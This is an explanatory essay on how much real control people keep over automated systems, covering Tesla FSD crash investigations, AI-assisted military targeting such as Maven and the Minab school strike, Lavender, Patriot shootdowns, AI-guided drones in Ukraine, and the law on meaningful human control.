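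NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in which the alert was missing or came too late for the driver to react. In these crashes, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

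A late warning is especially harmful in fog. Suppose a driver is travelling at 62 mph when a stopped car appears 100 metres ahead, the farthest that she and her car's cameras can see. She would reach it in 3.6 seconds. If the alert comes immediately and she takes the average 2.72 seconds to respond, she has about 24 metres left to brake, but she needs 55. Her car therefore has to warn her about the fog before an obstacle appears, or slow down.

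Tesla started work on an update to the detection software on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA is concerned about missing and late warnings in both the original and the updated software.

Tesla also made one of the alerts less noticeable. According to the July letter, a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA wants to know why. In the few experiments that made the comparison, drivers responded 1.41 seconds faster to a takeover request with sound than to one they could only see, and a car at 62 mph travels 39 metres in that time. Tesla may have had a defensible reason, since drivers learn to ignore an alarm that sounds too often, and Bainbridge warned that too many flashing red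 lights confuse operators. But a driver who is looking away needs the alert most, and she will miss a silent yellow message.

In the letter, NHTSA says that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they had to intervene. It also asks for documents connected with "Radar Saves Us", an internal Tesla paper that it thinks is relevant to the limits of a system that relies on cameras. Tesla had until August 12, 2026 to answer. After an engineering analysis, NHTSA can close the case or seek a recall. Upgrading an investigation to an engineering analysis doesn't establish that there is a defect.

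According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, this was the third federal investigation of FSD then under way. Another, opened in October 2025, concerns cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. It covers 2.9 million vehicles, and NHTSA had 62 complaints by that December. Many of the drivers said the car gave no warning before it behaved erratically, which is the silent failure described above. NHTSA noted that the violations seemed to occur most often at intersections, where a driver may have very little time to intervene after seeing that the car isn't going to stop.

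Like Tesla, comma.ai is under investigation. In September 2026, NHTSA opened a case on its driver-assistance software, openpilot, after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*).

### The accelerator override in Texas

Sometimes a driver's intervention makes things worse. On the evening of June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove down a residential street in Katy, Texas, where the limit was 30 mph. It continued straight through the junction at the end of the street and hit a house at more than 70 mph, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver had switched on Full Self-Driving (FSD), but data from the car showed that he overrode it before the crash by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary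 account by the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

The driver had told police that he was using the self-driving software, and early coverage did not settle what role it played. Tesla's head of AI replied on X that the driver had overridden the software (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) and that the pedal was still down after the impact. The NTSB published its findings on July 15, and Fortune (2026) wrote that they suggested the software was not to blame.

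The driver seems to have controlled the speed by pressing the accelerator, but that doesn't explain why he pressed it. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that he told police he had passed out, and that his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". He might have pressed the pedal on purpose, mistaken it for the brake or lost consciousness with his foot on it, and each would have different implications for design. If he had passed out, he made no decision, and the car responded to the weight of his foot as it would to a deliberate press. The Next Web's summary says the NTSB found that the driver caused the crash, but the agency has not yet determined the probable cause.

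Cars let the driver's accelerator pedal override the automated system because the person supervising needs to be able to overrule it. A car that wouldn't accelerate could strand her in front of a lorry. The drawback is that the car also accelerates when she presses the pedal by mistake. A rule that treated full throttle towards a house differently from full throttle on a slip road might have helped in Katy, but the car would have to tell the two situations apart correctly when the driver seems to disagree with it.

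### What crash data can and can't show

The Katy crash counts as one in which the system was engaged. Under a standing order from NHTSA, carmakers must report a fatal crash if a Level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The window is sensible, because otherwise a crash caused by a system failure would be counted as an ordinary human crash if the driver grabbed the wheel a second before impact. But the window also includes crashes that the driver caused by intervening, so counting a system as engaged does not mean it was at fault.

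Police reports have the opposite weakness, since they can miss that the system was engaged. On August 22, 2026, a Tesla in New Jersey crossed the median and killed the driver of an oncoming SUV. Police said the Tesla's driver had lost control. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) matched the crash to Tesla's federal report, which marks the system as "Verified Engaged". Tesla redacted the details, so the federal report doesn't show what the system did. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more cases from the same kind of records.

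The count may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes involving FSD, and the agency thinks this could have led to under-reporting for some periods.

Even a complete count of crashes wouldn't give a crash rate without the number of miles driven, and a fair comparison of rates also needs the same kinds of road, weather, car and driver. In an invented example, cars crash once per million miles on city streets and 0.2 times per million on motorways, with or without a supervised system. If 90% of the miles driven with the system are on motorways, its crash rate will be 0.28 per million miles. If only 40% of manual miles are on motorways, the manual rate will be 0.68. The system would then appear to prevent more than half of all crashes, even though it prevents none. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage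 by driving mode and vehicle model, which would help, but it didn't ask for the type of road in that request.

Crash rates also measure the car and driver together. A low rate could mean that the car rarely fails, or that it fails often and attentive drivers prevent the crashes. To tell which, researchers would need to know when drivers stepped in and what would have happened if they hadn't. The second is as hard to establish as what a jailed defendant would have done if released. So a low crash rate under supervision doesn't show that the car would be safe as a driverless taxi.

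Individual crashes can still be good evidence of how a system fails. Nine collisions can show that FSD kept driving in glare or dust without warning anyone that the cameras couldn't see, though they can't establish whether it makes driving safer overall. A system could have that defect and still prevent more crashes than it causes, and NHTSA can require a company to fix a safety defect without first determining whether the system saves lives overall.

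## How much does a person decide in an AI-assisted strike?

How much a person decides in an AI-assisted strike depends on the weapon and on what software has done before the person sees anything. People who approve strikes are usually far from the target and have to rely on images and records that others prepared, whereas a driver can check what her car is doing by looking at the road.

The pilot of a remote-controlled drone watches live video, picks out an object and steers the drone onto it. When software proposes a list of targets, staff approve or reject them, and someone else launches the weapon. A person who launches a drone that selects its own target chooses where it flies and which kinds of object it looks for, and may only learn afterwards what it attacked. The pilot and the staff who approve targets are in the loop, but the person who launches a self-targeting drone is out of it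 unless a radio link lets them call the drone back.

### From satellite image to launch

The US military calls the steps that lead to a strike the kill chain. A deliberate target, one that staff choose in advance, usually starts as an entry in a database that the Defense Intelligence Agency maintains. Each location has a number, and a particular office has to keep its entry up to date, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a reprinted Washington Post report. Before the war with Iran, Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Staff used to spend hours preparing such a list, but with Maven much of that work took several minutes, officials told Bloomberg, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

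Accounts differ on what language models contributed. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises earlier press reports, Anthropic's model Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) writes that models like Claude scan and summarise documents for Maven and are far from being able to make targeting decisions.

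The table follows a deliberate target through the sequence.

| Step | What software does | What people see and decide |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Combines images, intercepted signals and reports | An analyst studies an image and records what the site is |
| Proposing targets | Suggests sites, gives coordinates, ranks them | Planners see a label, a location and a priority |
| Checking | Compares old and new satellite images if someone asks | Reviewers decide whether the record still looks right |
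| Legal review | Brings the file together | A lawyer judges whether the object described is a lawful target |
| Approval | Shows weapons, distances and timing | A commander, usually a three-star officer, accepts or refuses |
| Release | Guides the missile to its coordinates | A launch crew receives a location and an order |
| Assessment | Helps to evaluate the damage | Analysts judge what the weapon hit |

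The people near the end of this sequence mostly see conclusions. A lawyer can say that a naval headquarters is a lawful target, but her legal training won't tell her if a building listed as one is now something else. Albergotti reports that reviewers check the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they usually ask for computer vision software to compare satellite images in detail. So the software that is best at finding changes is used only after a person has become suspicious.

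Software can also make mistakes when it identifies objects by itself. Pentagon figures published in 2024 put Maven's accuracy at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts, Air Force Times reports. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The system has changed a lot since then, so these figures may be out of date. They matter most for vehicles and other things that the software has to find. A building in a database already has a label, which may be wrong for reasons unrelated to image recognition.

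### The school at Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Parents were hurrying to collect their children because the bombing had begun. The strike didn't involve a drone, but it is the best-documented failure of human checking around AI-assisted targeting. As of late November 2026, the Pentagon had not published its investigation, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg.

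Nobody has published a final count of the dead at the school. Iranian state media first reported at least 175 and later 168, the figure in Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Bloomberg put the total at nearly 200 in June and at more than 150 in September. A UN fact-finding mission also says more than 150, according to The National's *Iran protest crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity, UN mission says* (2026). It counts at least 178 dead in the school strike and a strike on a sports complex in Lamerd combined. Since 22 died in Lamerd, that leaves at least 156 at the school. Estimates of the number of children killed vary much less, at about 120.

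The school building had once been part of a naval base belonging to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The Washington Post analyzed satellite images and found that a wall had separated the building from the base since 2015, and that it had its own entrances by early 2016. The school operated openly, and its play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017.

In 2019, an American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and noted them in a digital tool. Bloomberg reported in the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) that the remark never reached commanders because the tool was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets. Analysts reviewed the same building several more times in the following years, but nobody corrected the entry. The New York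 Times found that targeting staff were using seven-year-old images.

The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s, and people often have to update it by hand. Its more automated replacement is years late. Old entries were a known problem. In the mid-2010s, some of the targeting data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, the Pentagon began updating several thousand outdated targets there. Updating the critical ones alone took more than a year.

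Before the attack on Iran, staff had far less time. They had to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets within days of negotiations collapsing, according to The New Indian Express. If they had three days, that would be about one target every four minutes, day and night. Many people worked in parallel, so each target could have had longer, but nobody could have repeated the North Korean effort. Planners had also added hundreds of locations in the last few weeks before the attack.

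Commanders can order an extra check called target vetting, in which officials look at new images and at any disagreement about what a site is. Such a check might have found the analyst's remark. It is optional, although a former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it before the first day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". US Central Command, which ran the attack, reviewed its targets beforehand, but it is unclear whether it used target vetting.

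The Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm might also have asked who was in the building. The Pentagon built up these teams after an American drone strike killed 10 civilians in Kabul in 2021. They map the civilians around a target and suggest less dangerous ways to strike it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then cut the teams by roughly 90%, and Central Command's went from 10 people to one. No one on that team reviewed the Minab site. The officials attribute this both to the cuts and to a decision to keep the team out of planning. They don't know whether a review would have caught the mistake.

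Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but the officials could not explain where this expectation came from. They said people relied too much on Maven's AI, although the wrong label had been in the official database for years before Maven used it.

### Why so many people missed one error

Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders normally all help approve a target. The New Indian Express reports that at Minab, confidence in the site's military label stayed high throughout. Having several people check a target may add little protection if they all check it against the same record.

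Many people can review a target without any of them checking it independently. In a hypothetical case where five reviewers each have an even chance of noticing a wrong target, independently of the others, only one wrong target in 32 gets past all five. But if all five read the same mistaken record for 80% of wrong targets, and nobody looks beyond it, all of those targets get through, along with one in 32 of the rest, or about 81% in total. Doubling the number of reviewers to ten would only reduce this to about 80%. A single reviewer who always compared the record with a recent photograph could catch far more wrong targets.

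The staff who waited for Maven to warn them seem to have made an error of omission. Relying on the absence of a warning can be reasonable. If 20 of 1,000 target records are out of date and the software flags 95% of those, only one outdated record goes unflagged, so a target without a flag is very probably current. If the software doesn't check for outdated records, all 20 go unflagged. An unflagged target looks the same on screen in both cases, so a reviewer can't learn anything from the lack of a warning unless she knows what the software checks for.

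### Was the software at fault?

Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in intelligence. It said there was no evidence that its software was at fault at Minab. Two people familiar with the contracts agreed that the government has the main responsibility for data quality, but said users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

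After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that the kind of check staff expected was technically possible, though it doesn't show that Maven had malfunctioned.

In March, soon after the strike, former military officials told Albergotti that people were to blame. They said the intelligence staff who built up target lists over many years had failed to recognise the changes or record them in the right place. Gizmodo reported that anonymous officials had told the New York Times that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause. Bloomberg's later reports support the officials on where the error came from. But the reports also describe people relying on software to catch the error, so AI may have weakened the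 check without causing the original mistake.

Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because a closer look at satellite images or an internet search could have revealed the school. Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. This is a good argument for software designed to look for such evidence, but it poorly describes what happened, since Maven processed the target and recommended it for the first day.

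Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's Maven project, said there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, is more concerned with how mistakes like this repeat. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that AI that copies the existing process can speed up the same kind of error. The former officials O'Connor interviewed were less critical of the software than the article's headline is. They said the systems had largely done what they were programmed to do, and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

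In September, the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and that the failure to verify the target went beyond negligence. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission thinks the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. The mission also says that American forces relied on unverified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there. The officials Bloomberg cited did not mention this intelligence. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, which is not legally binding.

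### Lavender and the Gospel

Reports about Israel's war in Gaza describe people approving strikes in far less time. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. They said it marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. Another system, the Gospel, proposed buildings to strike.

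One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. The armed groups have no women in those roles, so a woman on the list would be an obvious mistake. The officers also said that the army had checked a sample and found Lavender correct about 90% of the time. If that rate held across the list, about 3,700 of its 37,000 people were wrongly marked. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve the whole list in about 206 hours.

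The main weakness in this check is that the officer confirmed only that the target was a man. Abraham's sources said that the software could mark a man because he shared a militant's name or had acquired a militant's old phone. Confirming his sex would reveal neither mistake, so *c* in the earlier formula would be close to zero for them, even if the officer always identified the sex correctly.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people the army could attack. It said analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the requirements of international law and the military's own rules. The dispute is therefore partly about whether officers did the required examination. The anonymous officers may be wrong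 about how common the practice was, but a written rule doesn't prove that people followed it. The military has not published records of review times that would let outsiders check.

The Gospel is less contested, because the Israeli military itself said in November 2023 that it used the system to produce targets quickly and that the system gave recommendations to human analysts. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in an interview that year that a target-producing machine had generated 100 targets a day during the 2021 fighting in Gaza, compared with about 50 a year in the past. At that pace, reviewing every target as carefully as before would take more than 700 times as many hours in total, unless the software also makes each review faster without making it worse.

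### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot accidents mentioned earlier show that misplaced trust in a military system's classification is older than today's AI. On March 23, 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar and would have been a direct threat to the battery.

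A British board of inquiry explained why the operators didn't catch the mistake. The system's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad, because many kinds exist around the world. The Tornado didn't respond to the electronic signal that checks whether an aircraft is friendly, probably because its equipment was faulty. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew knew less about the air traffic around them. They had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

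On April 2, another Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 fighter and killed its pilot, after the system reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, says an officer ordered the crew to bring the launchers to a ready state, which was not an order to fire. But the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready, with no further human action and no decision by the crew to shoot.

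The Patriot operators had reason to fear waiting too long, since a real missile could have killed them. But they needed to consider how many friendly aircraft were in the air. In a hypothetical example, 10 enemy missiles and 10,000 friendly flights pass a battery. If the software recognises every missile but mistakes one in 1,000 friendly flights for a missile, it gives 10 correct alarms and 10 false ones. An operator who knows only that the software is right about 99.9% of friendly flights may trust an alarm that is as likely to be wrong as right. In 2005, the Pentagon's Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, found that Patriot operation had been largely automatic and recommended giving operators more control.

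### Why jamming encourages terminal guidance

A drone pilot with a clear video link can see the target and change her mind almost until impact. In Ukraine, both sides try to break that link by jamming, which means transmitting radio noise on the frequencies drones use. Jamming works best near the target, where the drone is close to the enemy's jammer and far from its own pilot.

Radio signals weaken with the square of distance in open space. If the pilot's transmitter and the jammer are equally powerful, the jamming that reaches the drone is stronger than the pilot's commands by a factor of

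(distance to the pilot ÷ distance to the jammer)²

Suppose the jammer is beside the target, 10 km from the pilot. Halfway there, the drone receives both signals at equal strength. When it is 1 km from the target, the jamming is 81 times as strong as the commands, and at 100 metres it is almost 10,000 times as strong. Radio links can tolerate a lot of noise, and hills or buildings change the figures, but a pilot is most likely to lose control just before impact.

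Terminal guidance gets around this with software on the drone that steers it through the last stretch. The pilot marks an object in the video while the link still works. The software finds the same object in each new image and steers towards it, so the attack can continue without a signal. Kramer, in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, a New York Times report, explains that AI on earlier drone models in the war did only this "last mile" work, after a person had selected the target. Pilots have also become prime targets, which is another reason to make drones less dependent on them.

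A fibre-optic cable lets the pilot keep control despite jamming, but the drone has to drag the cable behind it. Jamming also blocks satellite navigation. Ukrainian military intelligence thinks this is why the Russian V2U drone compares its camera images with stored photographs of the terrain, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. A drone with a camera and a computer for navigation already has much of the equipment it would need to look for targets.

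With terminal guidance, a person still chooses the target but may not be able to call off the attack. A drone flying at 100 km/h takes 36 seconds to cover the last kilometre, long enough for a civilian car to stop beside a military truck. An artillery crew can't recall a shell either, but the software adds a risk that the drone will lose track of the truck and follow something that looks like it.

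It is harder for software to find the target itself. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer quoted by Air Force Times, said that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are all camouflaged. If a pilot has already found a truck under a net, the software doesn't have to find it.

### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

The Russian drone that hit Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 appears to have been designed to choose its own target. Such weapons are a central concern of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 and of the treaty talks in Geneva. The drone, a cheap, mass-produced fixed-wing Molniya, was flying towards a petrol station in a group of about six. It failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. It killed Tetiana Bubynets,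 a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48.

Ukrainian investigators inferred from several clues that no pilot had picked the drone's final target. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists them:

- The drones carried cameras but had no antennas for communicating with an operator.
- None of the group was transmitting radio signals.
- Inside the drones were Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that can run image recognition and cost a few hundred dollars.
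- The module in the Zaporizhzhia drone had no encryption. Investigators found stored images of the terrain and code that, they said, showed which kinds of object the drone had learned to recognise and attack, such as propane tanks.

A missing antenna proves little by itself, because a drone can fly a preprogrammed route without one. Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, a Romanian version of the New York Times report, acknowledges this but adds that such a drone wouldn't need an Nvidia chip. That is true of a simple autopilot, but a drone that navigates by comparing the ground with stored images could use the chip even if a person had chosen the exact point of impact. The code is therefore the strongest evidence, because a list of objects to attack is of no use for navigation.

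The code is also the hardest part for outsiders to verify. Reporters photographed the modules in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were, but the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the New York Times article. Readers have to rely on Ukrainian investigators, whose country is at war with the drone's makers, for what the code contains. The investigators' explanation of the evidence is the most plausible one, but independent experts would need access to the module to confirm it.

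The immediate cause of the three deaths was a navigation failure, as the drone hit a wall on the way to its target. Even if the investigators are right, the software didn't single out the people who died. A pilot with a video link might have avoided the building, though piloted drones crash too. The drone's operators, not its software, sent an explosive to a petrol station in a city. Local air defence officials say Russia has repeatedly aimed its test drones at pumps and propane tanks. Better image recognition would have made the drone more likely to hit the civilian object its operators sent it to attack.

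Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the New York Times that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Drones had probably already killed people without a person choosing the target. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports a Ukrainian manufacturer's claim that, in a 2024 test near Bakhmut, ten quadcopters flew towards the front with instructions to destroy everything they encountered and killed two Russian soldiers. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, said his country had also tested a fully autonomous system against fuel depots and military equipment in occupied Crimea, and that it killed no civilians.

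A drone without an antenna can't report what it hit, but Russian forces often send reconnaissance drones that can record the strikes, and Ukrainians suspect that spies in Zaporizhzhia report the damage. People there have set up plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the drones' image recognition, which would be much less likely to fool a human pilot.

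## What do laws require of the human, and can people meet the demand?

Laws on weapons, courts and cars all give someone a duty to supervise the machine, but they seldom state how well that person must do it. The ideal behind these laws is usually called meaningful human control, which ties a person's blame to their understanding, time and power. Liu and Xu (2025) write in *Human-controllable AI* that the British campaign group Article 36 introduced the term in a 2013 report on British weapons. They add that the term still has no universally accepted definition and isn't part of international humanitarian law, which governs how armies may fight.

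### Tracking and tracing

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control by applying a theory of moral responsibility to people and machines working together. The theory, by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, holds that a person is responsible for an act if the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own.

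Their first condition, tracking, requires the whole system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation. One can test this by imagining different facts, such as children at the target, and asking whether the system would detect them and hold fire. Getting the right answer in the cases seen so far isn't enough. In one well-known demonstration, an image classifier appeared to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

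The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand both what it may do and that others may fairly hold them responsible for it. That person need not be present when the harm occurs, because responsibility can rest on an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car, but he is responsible for the crash because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive. The same person must have both kinds of understanding. If programmers know a weapon's weaknesses but think its use is the commander's business, and the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon, nobody meets the condition.

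On this account, a person can control a weapon without approving each attack. Some scholars instead insist on a human decision shortly before every strike. Others think commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that control at a distance is possible, but they doubt that following a procedure gives a commander the necessary understanding. They also stress that control doesn't make an action right. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon on a town is guilty because he or she has control of it.

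The two conditions can give different results, as in the case of the school at Minab. The American targeting process failed the tracking condition, because the building stayed on the target list long after it had become a school. The tracing condition is harder to judge, because the analyst who noticed the changes didn't approve the strike, and the commanders who approved it may not have known about them. But commanders could have ordered extra vetting. If they chose not to, their responsibility may trace back to that choice, as the driver's traces back to his drinking.

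When a court uses COMPAS in sentencing, tracking depends mostly on the judge, who can take into account facts that don't change the score, such as a defendant's new job or sick child. Tracing is difficult because the judge passes sentence without seeing how COMPAS weighs the facts. The company knows the weights but doesn't decide the sentence. The judge might still meet the tracing condition without the formula if she knew how often the scores are wrong and for which kinds of defendant.

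In the Full Self-Driving crashes in poor visibility, tracking failed because the software did not detect that its cameras were impaired, or warned the driver too late. A driver who knew about the problem would have had reason to slow down. The actual drivers may also have accepted responsibility for their cars without knowing the cars' condition, so tracing might depend on whether engineers at Tesla understood the cameras' limits and considered themselves responsible for them.

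Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* applies tracking to cars that switch between manual and automated driving, and compares it with the idea of control in engineering and traffic psychology. The crash in Katy shows how the two can differ. If the driver had passed out with his foot on the accelerator, the car was responding to his foot but not to any reason of his.

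### From weapons to courts

In *The Human Control Over Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) apply the idea of meaningful human control from the weapons debate to judges. They give the human three roles in both settings: to stop or repair the machine's mistakes, to be accountable for the outcome, and to make sure that a moral agent makes decisions about people's lives, freedom and property.

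How much control these roles require depends on the task, the setting and how the software works. For weapons, Amoroso and Tamburrini would by default have a person pick the targets or choose among several that the software suggests. They would allow weaker control only through internationally agreed exceptions, such as defence against incoming missiles. A targeter who can only accept or reject a target that the software has picked would have less control than their default requires, even though he is in the loop.

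For courts, they describe four arrangements and suggest where each might be acceptable.

| Arrangement | Where Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept it |
|---|---|
| A judge decides with help from a program | Generally, if the judge has training, understands the tool and isn't swayed by automation bias |
| A program recommends a decision, and the judge must justify any departure | Routine matters, and at most decisions on fundamental rights |
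| A program issues a binding decision, which a judge checks only if a party asks | Routine matters, but not personal freedom or family relationships |
| A program issues a final decision | Only where people can give up the right at stake and everyone concerned gives informed consent |

They would also demand more human control over software based on deep learning, because it can be unpredictable and hard to explain. Such software may do very well in most cases and then make a mistake no competent lawyer would make.

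The earlier model of blame shows a weakness in the second arrangement. If a judge must write reasons only when she departs from the recommendation, overriding it takes more work and exposes her to more criticism than following it. Requiring reasons for every decision would remove that difference.

### What the Pentagon requires

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each strike. In a 2018 paper, the US government explained that the appropriate level can vary with the weapon, the kind of fighting and the function involved. On this reading, a commander can exercise judgment by deciding where, when and why to use a weapon that then finds its own targets.

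The directive distinguishes autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input, from semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular column of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank doesn't. A drone that steers itself over the final stretch to a truck its pilot has marked is therefore semi-autonomous. A drone with instructions to attack any propane tank it finds would be autonomous, even if its operators had chosen the city.

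Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military puts them into service. Before giving the second approval, the officials must verify that the controls, training and procedures for the weapon have been shown to allow appropriate human judgment. The weapon must also stay within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for further input.

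The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from this senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons. It also exempts supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks that humans could hardly keep up with, provided the weapons target objects rather than people. A Patriot battery defending a base against missiles seems to qualify, even though Patriot operators have trusted wrong classifications in the past. Exempt weapons still need testing and a design that allows for human judgment. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for urgent military need, and Congress now requires the Pentagon to report such waivers.

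The directive places few demands on the officer who reviews Maven's proposals. It doesn't cover software that isn't a weapon system. If targeting software is part of a weapon, the combination counts as semi-autonomous as long as an operator decides which targets to attack. Either way, the directive sets no minimum time for reviewing each target and no minimum share of the software's errors that the officer must catch.

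Critics object mainly to the word "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) argues that the 2023 revision missed a chance to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 original, and the Arms Control Association notes that the key phrase is still unexplained. According to CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, the phrase has been central to the US position at the United Nations, so changing it would have been very significant. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic adds that the directive applies only to the Department of Defense, not to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, or to the police.

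A flexible standard makes sense because a crew with one minute to stop a missile can't deliberate like staff planning a strike for next week. But outsiders can't show that the Pentagon has fallen short if they don't know what level of human judgment it considers appropriate for a given weapon.

American policy may also be moving away from human approval. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes an unpublished revision of targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April. The doctrine describes an expected move from systems in which a human initiates actions to systems in which AI initiates them and a human monitors. It says the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems", but warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop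 for critical operational decisions. Both statements could be true, because the official was describing current practice and the doctrine passage is about the future. According to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the report, a presidential memorandum in early June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons.

### The Geneva talks

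No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the general laws of war apply to them. Countries have discussed the subject for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. On September 4, 2026, the treaty's group of government experts reached consensus on a text setting out elements of a possible agreement, but left open whether that agreement would be legally binding.

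The convention's review conference met in Geneva from November 16 until the early hours of November 21. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. The conference did not open treaty negotiations. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

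In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

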